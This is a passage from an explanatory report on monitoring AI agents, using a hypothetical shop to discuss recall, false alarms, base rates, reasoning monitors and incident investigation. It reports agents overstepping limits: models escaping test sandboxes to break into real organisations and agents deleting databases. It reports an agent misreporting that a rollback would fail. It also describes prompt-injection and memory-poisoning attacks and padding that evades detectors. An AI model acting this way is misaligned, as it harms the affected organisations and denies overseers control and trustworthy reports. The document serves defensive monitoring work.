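| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If the false-alarm rates held for all of the shop's 20,000 daily calls, the filter alone would wrongly flag about 1,700 calls a day, and both stages together would wrongly flag about 80. The number of real cases among the alerts would depend on how common misuse is, which the next section covers.

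The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, so the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, at the shop, a monitor could mistake a customer's "please just sort this out" for approval of an exchange she never requested.

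Human approval may be a worse safeguard than it appears. In the study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's commands. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

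Anthropic sells the product and ran the study. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline during the session suggests that if the shop asks an employee to approve hundreds of refunds a day, the employee may stop reading them.

The same announcement describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The monitor missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic had already studied some of those attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic had never received, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught.

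### Using rules to choose what the model reads

Reviewing every call with a language model takes time and money. The October 2026 paper by Zhang, Yang and Xu, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tests a cheaper method. Fixed rules screen every pending action, and a language model reviews only those that match a rule. A rule can match a single action, such as a command that contains certain text, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.

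The model that reviews a selected action receives the task, the recent part of the trace and a description of the rules that matched. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the whole run after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. In live use, it would then block the action and stop the agent.

The researchers didn't write the final rules by hand. They started with one broad rule that selected any action that could change something or send information out. Another language model then read examples of missed misuse and false alarms, and proposed better rules and better instructions for the reviewer. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised this score:

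J = recall − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (cost ÷ starting cost)

Cost here means tokens, the pieces of text that language-model providers charge for. On the 80 runs used for tuning, the starting version had a recall of 0.475 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so its score was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, the score was 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15.7 ÷ 34.3), or about 0.829. Cutting the starting version's cost to zero would raise its score by only 0.1, so the score favours catching more misuse.

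The data came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which agents use a command line, files, a browser and a chat with simulated colleagues. Some colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe. The researchers replayed published runs by four older models, Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each run has two labels, one from a program that checks the final state and one from a language model that reads the run. The researchers kept only the 303 runs on which the two labels agreed.

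They reserved 149 of these runs (81 unsafe and 68 safe) for the final test, all on tasks they had not used for tuning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the actions.

| Arrangement | Recall | False-alarm rate | Actions reviewed per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reviews every action | 81.5% (66 of 81) | 11.8% (8 of 68) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| The starting rule selects actions | 37.0% (30 of 81) | 13.2% (9 of 68) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
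| The tuned rules select actions | 72.8% (59 of 81) | 5.9% (4 of 68) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69 percent fewer tokens than full review and caught seven fewer unsafe runs. If the shop's 2,000 daily sessions averaged as much text as the test runs, full review would take about 96 million tokens a day and the tuned version about 29 million. The saving could be larger at the shop, where harmless sessions are far more common than in this test. The researchers changed the rules and the reviewer's instructions together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

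Full review caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned version missed. In five, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were the browser clicks mentioned earlier, whose records left out the button's text, and the other three were a software upgrade, a call from a Python program and a final report. In the remaining five runs, the model reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Adding rules could therefore fix only about half of these misses.

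The recall figure also depends on the researchers' unusual choice to count refusals by the model provider's safety system as detections. The system refused 15 of the 347 review requests, apparently because the traces contained harmful material, and 14 of the 59 detections rest on a refusal alone. Without those 14, recall would be at least 55.6 percent. This is a minimum because the review of a run stopped at the first refusal. In one case, the refusal disappeared when the researchers removed the word "silently" from the task, so a refusal may reflect the wording more than the agent's conduct. An operator can still block an action when the provider refuses to review it, as the paper recommends, but should count these cases separately.

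The low false-alarm rate is uncertain too. On a different set of 74 runs, used to check the tuning, the tuned version wrongly flagged 8 of 33 safe runs (24.2 percent), while the starting version wrongly flagged 4. Across both sets, the tuned version wrongly flagged 12 of 101 safe runs, about twice the rate in the table.

Part of the difference comes from the rule that three suspicious labels flag a run. The rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm in the final test, but two correct detections and five false alarms in the other set. The shop would have to choose the number of labels required using its own sessions, because a number that works for one kind of task may do badly on another.

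The researchers also built two small simulations with several agents. In one, an outsider tried to obtain a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed under the pretext of maintenance. Both full review and the gate caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless runs, and the gate cut token use by more than 80 percent. However, the harmless runs were easy, since they set off the gate only once. The researchers suggest adding harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, such as a deletion that somebody requested.

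The benchmark data leave out runs in which an agent attempted something unsafe but didn't complete it. The test therefore gives no estimate of how well the system detects these near misses, which an operator would most like to find early.

### Locating the mistake in a trace

An employee who receives an alert about a session still has to find the step that went wrong, which may be one of hundreds. Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models can find that step, using 126 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Eleven models each read every run once and named one step per run.

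GPT-5.5 scored highest, choosing the marked step in 45.2 percent of runs, but its lead over the next three models was too small to establish which was best. Random guessing scored 11.9 percent, and the best method without a language model, which used the structure of the run, scored 21.1 percent. In separate repeated tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50 percent.

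The models received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some may have missed evidence in the full text. The runs also contain ordinary mistakes, which may be harder or easier to locate than misuse. For the shop, the results suggest using the model's answer as a place to start reading. If the model picks out the 120-euro refund, the employee should still read back to the earlier message where the customer invented the compensation rule.

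These results come from runs already known to have ended badly. A live monitor has to assess an action before its consequences appear, so a method that explains past failures well may not give good warnings.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this text as well as the tool calls. The reasoning may help the shop identify the cause of a bad refund, which the payment record doesn't show. For example, the reasoning might include "she gave no order number, so I'll use the latest one".

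OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than one that read only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything questionable, also helped, though most of the benefit came from reading its reasoning about the question rather than its answer alone.

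OpenAI cautions that the tests may not be realistic enough to predict how well a monitor works in ordinary use. Monitors' performance also varied by subject. On one test of whether a model was trying to please the user, a monitor could learn very little from the model's reasoning. This is discouraging for monitoring customer-service agents, which might grant refunds to please customers.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning works only if people can follow the reasoning and it includes everything the model had to work out to reach its result. A harmful action that requires planning should then leave a readable plan, but a wrong refund that needs hardly any thought may leave nothing useful, even if the agent hides nothing. The method may also be becoming less dependable. In a model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits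 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models.

Claude Code's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic explains that it leaves out the agent's reasoning so that the agent's justifications can't influence the decision, and leaves out tool results because planted instructions usually enter through them. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also read the agent's messages and the tool results was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

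Anthropic accepts that leaving out tool results limits what the monitor can check. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a search result or made it up. The shop would have the same problem with a refund on an order number that the customer never gave.

The two companies' findings conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's tests often concerned why a model did something, while Anthropic's monitor decides whether a user authorised an action. Anthropic also added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so its comparison doesn't show which of them made the monitor perform worse. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary, because a harmful action can follow innocent-looking reasoning, and reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action.

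The shop could therefore decide whether to block a call based on the customer's messages and the call itself, and keep the agent's reasoning for an employee who investigates an alert. Some providers don't share the full reasoning, so the shop may not always be able to save it. Any reasoning it does save should go into the restricted store with the raw customer messages, because it can repeat the same private details.

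## Measuring whether the monitoring works

A monitor that does well in a published test can still send the shop almost nothing but false alerts, because misuse is far more common in the tests than in an ordinary day of customer service.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one in 5,000 of the shop's sessions involves serious misuse, such as a refund to a fraudster or the theft of the customer list. With 2,000 sessions a day, that is 0.4 cases a day, or about 12 a month. A monitor with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent then produces:

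- 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 true alerts a day
- 1,999.6 × 0.01 ≈ 20 false alerts a day

Its precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real misuse, is 0.36 ÷ 20.36, or just under 2 percent. In general, if p is the share of sessions that involve misuse (the base rate), R the recall and F the false-alarm rate:

precision = p × R ÷ (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

Better recall would hardly improve precision, since even a monitor that caught everything would have a precision of about 2 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise precision to 15 percent. Precision is also higher for more common problems. The 80 unjustified refunds a month from the earlier example, most of them honest mistakes, amount to one session in 750. A monitor looking for those, with the original recall and false-alarm rate, would have a precision of about 11 percent.

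Security researchers have known about this effect since at least 2000, when Axelsson described it for intrusion detection systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) looked at 11 evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

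They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On AgentDrift, a set of synthetic traces, it flagged 84.7 percent of the attacked runs and 22.1 percent of the harmless ones. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, 7 percent of its alerts would be real. At the shop's base rate, it would raise about 440 false alerts a day, and only one alert in 1,300 would be real.

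A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions it sees. One of the simpler detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7 percent of harmless runs that resembled attacks. At a 2 percent attack rate, this difference alone lowers its precision from 11.7 percent to 3.9 percent. The shop's precision would depend on how many honest customers write in about three broken items at once.

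A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic for current monitors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether three recent language models could recognise agent decisions that users ought to hear about, and found false-alarm rates of 12 to 88 percent. *StepShield* (2026) reports a better result for a language model that looked for rogue agents, with a recall of 95.4 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent. The paper calculates a precision of 60 percent "at realistic base rates", but it uses a base rate of 8.1 percent, about 400 times the shop's. At the shop's rate of one session in 5,000, the monitor's precision would be 0.3 percent.

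Operators rarely publish real base rates. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is an exception. It describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude models attempted hacking exercises. In six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, a model got onto the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. A monitor with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would have flagged five or six of those runs and about 1,400 harmless ones. Its precision would have been only 0.4 percent, but reviewers would have had 99 percent fewer runs to read.

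A monitor with low precision can still be useful. If checking an alert takes five minutes, the shop's 20 false alerts take an employee less than two hours a day. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the alert threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Its detector had a precision of at least 97 percent on test data in which 87 percent of the runs had failed. With a recall of 63 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, precision would fall to 25 percent if one run in 20 failed, and to 6 percent if one in 100 did.

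The shop needs only ordinary sessions to set the threshold. If its employees have time for ten alerts a day, it can score last month's sessions and place the threshold so that 0.5 percent of them exceed it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets thresholds on harmless traffic in the same way, and notes that coarse scores can limit how low the false-alarm rate can go. If a monitor gives its highest score to 3 percent of harmless sessions, no threshold can bring the false-alarm rate below 3 percent without turning the alerts off.

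The shop also has to measure sessions and calls separately. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per call, with ten calls per session, could flag up to 10 percent of sessions. The actual share is usually lower because false alarms tend to occur in the same sessions. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor set to flag 5 percent of harmless calls flagged at least one call in 59 percent of the runs, whereas independent errors would have affected about 69 percent.

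### Requiring two monitors to agree

The shop could require two monitors to flag a session before raising an alert. If each has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, both will flag only 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions. Recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, but precision rises to 62 percent.

Real monitors rarely make independent errors, because they read the same records and flag the same sessions. An honest customer with three broken items may set off both the rule on repeated refunds and the language model. If the harness fails to record a call, both will miss it.

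Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for language models. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. With n judges and an average correlation c, the number of independent votes they are worth is

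n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The same correlation would remove most of the shop's gain. The chance that both monitors wrongly flag a harmless session would become F² + c × F × (1 − F), which is about 0.4 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

| Arrangement | Recall | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
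|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false alarms | 90% | 0.36 | 20 | 2% |
| One monitor, 0.1% false alarms | 90% | 0.36 | 2 | 15% |
| Two monitors, independent errors | 81% | 0.32 | 0.2 | 62% |
| Two monitors, correlation of 0.39 | 85% | 0.34 | 8 | 4% |

Kohli's models judged sentences, not agent sessions, so the last row is only an illustration. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The shop would probably gain more by pairing monitors that use different evidence, such as a language model that reads the conversation and a check that compares refunds with the warehouse's scans.

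### Estimating recall when nobody knows the true number

The shop can count its false alerts because employees read them, but it has no list of the misuse that nobody noticed. It can instead run a seeded test, which creates known cases. For example, an employee poses as a customer and plants instructions in an email, or a script makes the agent's account refund the same test order twice. The shop then counts how many of these cases the monitor flags. If the employees who read alerts don't know which cases are tests, the shop also learns whether they recognise misuse.

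A monitor can catch every case in a small test and still have a high miss rate. If it misses a share m of such cases, the chance that it catches all 30 is (1 − m)^30. With a miss rate of 9.5 percent, this chance is about 5 percent, so catching all 30 rules out only miss rates above about 9.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a miss rate above 1 percent, the shop would need about 300 tests without a miss.

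The calculation also treats all the tests as tests of the same kind of misuse. If the shop spreads 32 tests evenly over the eight failure modes in its effects table, each mode gets four. Even if the monitoring catches all four, its miss rate for that mode could still be as high as 53 percent.

Even 300 tests can mislead if they don't resemble real misuse. Test writers often know the monitor's rules and tend to reuse the same wording. Abbasi and colleagues found repeated text of this kind in two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the set of attacks described earlier, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6 percent of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs, so a simple text search could separate the two. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74 percent of harmless training runs and in under 5 percent of attacked ones.

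A detector that learns these patterns can score very well without learning much about misuse. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, a detector that read the full text of each run scored 0.996 on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo tasks, but the same kind of detector scored 0.52 after training on AgentDrift. AlignmentCheck, which the researchers trained on neither set, scored 0.93. They also added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in AgentDrift, which reduced one detector's recall from 77 to 3 percent. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent, but an attacker could easily try padding.

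Replaying real incidents avoids some of this artificiality. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and rebuilt 96 of them as 108 test cases. An agent placed in a rebuilt incident doesn't always repeat the mistake. In one check, harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions with independently rebuilt cases, and in 11 of 33 with the originals. The shop must therefore confirm that the misuse happened in a replay before it counts the lack of an alert as a miss. It can also feed the recorded tool calls to the monitor without running an agent.

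Public incidents are a biased sample, because somebody had to notice and report them. *The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records and warns that the share with real harm reflects how the cases were collected rather than the risk of using agents. A monitor may catch every database deletion replayed from public incidents and still miss a refund on the wrong order, which would not make the news.

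Reading a sample of unflagged sessions is the only one of these methods that can find misuse in the shop's own traffic without assuming what the misuse looks like. A purely random sample is impractical because misuse is so rare. If there are 12 cases a month and the monitor catches 90 percent of them, it misses about one case per 50,000 sessions. An employee who read 600 random sessions a month would find a missed case about once in seven years.

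The shop can improve its odds of finding missed cases by sampling where misuse is likely. Suppose alerts lead to nine real cases in a month, and 1,000 unflagged sessions contain a refund above 100 euros. An employee reads 200 of these, chosen at random, and finds one more case. This suggests about five missed cases among the 1,000 sessions and a recall of 9 ÷ 14, or 64 percent. But with only one case found in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent. The estimate also doesn't cover misuse in sessions without a large refund.

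Customer complaints offer another way to estimate a monitor's recall. If ten customers report a misdirected email and the monitor had already flagged six of those sessions, its recall for that kind of error is around 60 percent. On a larger scale, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. People complain only about effects they can see, so this method probably overstates how well a monitor catches data theft.

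### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the misuse and the operator recognising it. It has four parts, which the shop should measure separately. For example, suppose the agent refunds an order twice, making the second payment at 10:02 on a Tuesday.

| Part of the delay | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Until a signal exists | The second refund appears in the payment records | Seconds |
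| Until an alert fires | The nightly comparison of refunds and orders runs at midnight | 14 hours |
| Until someone reads it | An employee opens the alert at 9:00 on Wednesday | 9 hours |
| Until someone understands it | She establishes at 11:30 that the agent repeated a refund | 2.5 hours |

The total delay is about 25.5 hours, and a faster language model would not shorten it. If the shop ran the comparison every hour and had somebody read alerts within an hour, the delay would fall to 4.5 hours.

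For other kinds of misuse, a different part of the delay is the longest. A planted customer record produces no signal until a thief writes to it, which may take months. False alerts lengthen the third part of the delay because real alerts wait behind them. The fourth part may never end if the trace is incomplete.

The earliest break-in during Anthropic's hacking exercises, in April 2026, went undetected for at least 12 weeks even though the evidence was already on file. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment prompted it to look. It identified all three incidents on 24 July. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

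### How quickly organisations notice

Most of the available figures on detection time come from surveys, and they suggest that detection takes hours. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 600 security chiefs put the time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours, with another eight to respond. The survey, by the security company Trellix, also covers misuse by employees, and AI or other autonomous systems accounted for only 28 percent of the incidents.

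In Akeyless' *The 2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security Report* (2026), 400 security and IT staff estimated that they would take an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent. These are expectations rather than measured detection times. About a third expected to notice immediately or within minutes, 38 percent within hours and 16 percent within a day, while 8 percent expected to take longer, up to two weeks. Nobody answered that they would probably not detect it at all, and that confidence is hard to believe after Anthropic's experience with the organisations its models broke into.

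SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports similar results from a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Of these leaders, 32 percent said they could detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action within minutes, and 55 percent said they would need hours. Another 8 percent said they would find it only at a scheduled review, and 4 percent only after measurable harm.

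In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 58 percent of organisations said detection and response took five hours or longer. The question combined the two, so the answers don't show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 16 percent of the 445 respondents were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents.

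Investigating an alert also seems to be slow. TechFinitive's *AI moves in milliseconds, rendering check-the-box security audits useless* reports, citing figures from the software company Pathlock, that 13 percent of organisations could investigate a questionable AI action in real time and nearly a quarter could not reliably investigate it at all.

These data are poor. Security vendors paid for the surveys or carried them out, and the sponsor of the Cloud Security Alliance's survey also helped write the questions. Respondents gave their own estimates, which nobody appears to have checked against logs. The surveys also can't include incidents that respondents haven't discovered, which are the ones with the longest delays. Anthropic, for example, hadn't yet discovered the April break-ins in June 2026, so it would have left them out if asked then how quickly it noticed such incidents.

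A study of documented cases is less encouraging, though its data are equally thin. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53 percent of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning the monitoring in place did not flag them. The sample is small and selected, and it isn't limited to agents. The paper even counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software among its examples of AI failures.

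### Damage that takes seconds

Detection that takes hours looks useless against an agent that can delete a company's database in nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS. An alert can't stop the deletion if it arrives after the call has finished, even by milliseconds. This is an argument for spending money on narrower permissions and better backups instead of monitors.

The objection holds for a single act, but much of the harm comes afterwards. Suppose a fraudster finds a way to get 180 euros from the shop's agent and repeats it every hour. With the shop's original delay of 25.5 hours, he collects 26 refunds, or 4,680 euros. With a delay of 4.5 hours, he collects five, or 900 euros. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after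 about an hour. Its removal protected everyone who would have installed it later.

Detection also helps prevent repeat incidents by showing that a new rule is needed. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that handles agent incidents automatically. It contains the damage and repairs what it can, then writes a rule to prevent a recurrence.

Finally, an early alert leaves more time for recovery. If the shop keeps backups for seven days and takes eight to discover that the agent has overwritten customers' addresses, the last good copy is gone. The extra time helps only if the recovery method works. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a survey supported by the backup company Rubrik, only 30 percent of organisations said they had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's actions.

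None of this helps the customers whose addresses a stranger received in the first email. The shop therefore needs to stop an action beforehand if it causes serious harm faster than anyone could respond, and nobody can reverse it. Applied to the shop's tools, with a deletion tool added for comparison, this gives the following safeguards:

| Action | How soon the harm is complete | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
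| Look up one order | At once if the agent quotes it to a stranger, but limited to one customer | Alert afterwards; lookups are too frequent to hold |
| Refund up to 200 euros | Builds up over hours or weeks | Alert, plus a limit on refunds per customer |
| Email the logged-in customer | At once, but usually minor | Automatic check of the address before sending |
| Email anyone else, or attach a file of customer records | At once, and permanent | Approval before sending |
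| Export more than one customer's record | As soon as somebody copies or forwards the file | Approval before the export |
| Delete records | Seconds, unless the system can undo it | Approval, or an enforced undo period |

Many organisations already divide tasks this way. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by Business Wire, 53 percent let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones.

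Requiring approval for every large export avoids the base-rate problem, because it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising misuse. It works only if such exports are rare enough for an employee to examine each one properly, so the shop shouldn't also require approval for all 200 daily refunds.

An enforced delay interrupts people less than an approval step, because they have to act only when something looks wrong. The shop could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or keep deleted records for 30 days. But the delay has to be longer than the time the shop needs to detect the problem and act. The shop currently takes 25.5 hours, so a ten-minute hold wouldn't stop a harmful email unless a monitor could cancel it automatically.

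## Confirming an incident and finding its extent

An alert or a complaint shows only that something may have gone wrong. An employee has to find out what happened, whether the agent did it, and who else it affected. Some of the evidence may expire while she works.

Suppose the shop does not yet require approval for exports. On Monday 13 April, an advertisement for fake watches arrives at the address of one of the invented customers the shop planted in its database, so somebody probably has a copy of the customer list. The shop does not yet know which failure mode caused this effect.

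### Preserving the records

The employee starts with the records that will be deleted soonest. If the shop deletes raw customer messages after 30 days, tonight's clean-up will remove those from 14 March, so she turns the deletion off before she reads anything. She then copies the traces, export log, sent mail and network records to storage the agent can't reach, and notes each copy's fingerprint. She also asks the mail provider and the model provider to keep their records, which they may delete sooner than the shop would.

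The investigator also needs a copy of the agent's configuration, including its instructions, tool versions and exact model version. Without these, nobody can rerun the session under the same conditions.

Stopping the agent prevents further harm, but shutting down its computer can erase temporary files and anything held only in memory. Even before it has proof of an incident, the shop can instead turn off exports and outgoing attachments and leave order lookups running. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped all its hacking exercises after finding transcripts that suggested internet access. It identified the break-ins a day later.

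The agent shouldn't help confirm an incident or find its extent while it still has its tools. If an employee asks a coding agent to find out what went wrong, the agent may rerun a command or overwrite the file that would have explained the first failure.

### Identifying the run and testing rival explanations

The shop's export log lists three exports of the full customer list this year, all made with the same shared key.

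| Export | Time | Matching tool call | Planted customers in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March, 02:00 | None | 0; the shop added its first ten on 10 March |
| B | 19 March, 14:31 | Session 91507 | 10 |
| C | 2 April, 18:40 | None | 20; the shop added ten more on 25 March |

By Monday evening, the advertisement has reached all ten of the older planted addresses and none of the ten newer ones. Export A can't be the source, because it contains no planted customers. If the sender had used export C and picked ten of its 20 planted addresses at random, the chance of getting exactly the older ten would be 1 in 184,756. Export B is the likely source, unless the sender deliberately wrote only to older customers. In future, the shop could add a different invented customer to each export, so that one advertisement would identify the file.

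Session 91507 looks like the source of the incident, but a matching tool call isn't enough to confirm it. The employee should look for records that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the shop finds for export B |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary software fault | The model requested one record and the tool exported all of them | The model's original request names all customers |
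| An authorised act | An approval that covers this export | No approval; the customer had asked about a late parcel |
| An employee with the same key | A connection from the employee's computer | The connection came from the harness's computer, in the same second as the tool call |
| An outsider with a stolen key | A connection from an unfamiliar address | The same connection from the harness |
| Misuse by the agent | A request by the model, followed by the export | Both, with matching identifiers |

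Answering the same questions rules out export C as an incident. The connection came from the marketing manager's computer, and an approval from March names the printing company that received the file for a catalogue. The lack of a recorded tool call would not have been enough to rule it out, because a harness can fail to record a call.

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, an outsider may have manipulated the agent, or a software fault may have turned a small mistake into a large one. So the result for export B shows that the agent made the request, but not why.

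### Tracing the cause backwards

The trace of session 91507 shows the export at 14:31 and, a minute later, an email with the file attached. The employee can trace the arguments of those calls back to their sources, starting with the recipient's address. She searches everything the model read before 14:32 and finds the address in the customer's email, in white text on a white background, below an instruction to send "the full customer file for the audit".

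If the address appears nowhere in the session, the agent may have read it in an earlier one. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such cases by turning the agent's records into a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Some points represent lasting parts of the agent, such as its tools, instructions and long-term memory. Others represent steps in a run, such as an outside message, a goal, a piece of reasoning or an action. An arrow can show, for example, that an action wrote to memory or that a later step read from it. Labels on the points and arrows record where content came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

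An audit then has four steps:

1. Find a suspicious point, such as a tool call with a dangerous argument.
2. Follow the arrows backwards to the source.
3. Follow them forwards to the consequences.
4. Test the whole path against a written rule.

For tool misuse, the rule requires that the call's arguments be dangerous, that untrusted content or abnormal feedback influenced the call, and that the effects go beyond the task.

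In one of the paper's cases, an attacker gives the agent a command that deletes its working folder, presented as a routine maintenance rule. The agent takes it for a user's preference and stores it in long-term memory, and nothing else happens in that session. In a later session, the agent retrieves the entry and runs the command. The audit starts from the deletion, finds the same command in the memory entry the agent had just read, and traces that entry to the step that wrote it and then to the attacker's message. An investigator who read only the second session would have seen the deletion and an apparently legitimate preference, but no evidence of an attacker.

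Li and colleagues tested the method on the agent platform OpenClaw, using GPT-5. They staged four scenarios, based on attacks from earlier work, which together cover all ten entries in OWASP's list. The audit reconstructed the chain of events in all four. However, the researchers built the scenarios and wrote the rules themselves, and they report no recall or false-alarm rate. They also didn't compare using the graph with searching ordinary logs. So the cases show how the tracing works, but not how often it would succeed on an unfamiliar incident.

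The method depends on complete records, and the researchers acknowledge that missing ones would leave gaps in the path. They added recording code to OpenClaw to capture how it assembled the model's input, and they assume that nobody tampered with the resulting records. Their rules also fit attacks better than accidents. A refund on a guessed order number has an ordinary argument and no untrusted source, so it would satisfy neither of the first two conditions for tool misuse. The shop would need an outcome check, such as comparing refunds with returns, to know where to start tracing.

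Finding the text in the agent's input makes the text a likely cause, but the agent may have acted for another reason. The employee can test this by replaying the session in a copy of the shop's systems that holds only invented customers. If the agent exports the list in 13 of 20 replays with the hidden text and in none of 20 without it, the text is almost certainly the cause. Failing to reproduce the export would be weaker evidence that the text was not the cause, because if the text works only 5 percent of the time, 20 replays will all be harmless about 36 percent of the time.

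### The agent's own account

Investigators still need these checks when the agent can explain what it did. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder published the agent's written admission. The hosting company's account independently confirms the deletion, but nobody could verify the agent's stated reasons. The admission also could not establish whether the backups had survived, because that depended on the hosting company's systems.

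A user who relies on such an account might give up on records that still exist. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the July 2025 deletion on Replit. Fortune reported at the time that the agent had told its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

An investigator can try the rollback to confirm that the agent's statement about it was false. That wouldn't establish that the agent was lying, though many people said it was, because an agent that knew nothing about the recovery options could have written the same sentence.

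When a model is asked to explain its earlier tool calls, it generates new text from the question and the conversation so far. The conversation contains the calls, their results and sometimes the model's earlier reasoning, but not the internal calculations that led the model to choose those calls. The model can therefore produce a plausible reason in much the same way as an outsider who reads the transcript.

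A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the process it used. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got its correct answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, a reasonable explanation that did not match what they had observed.

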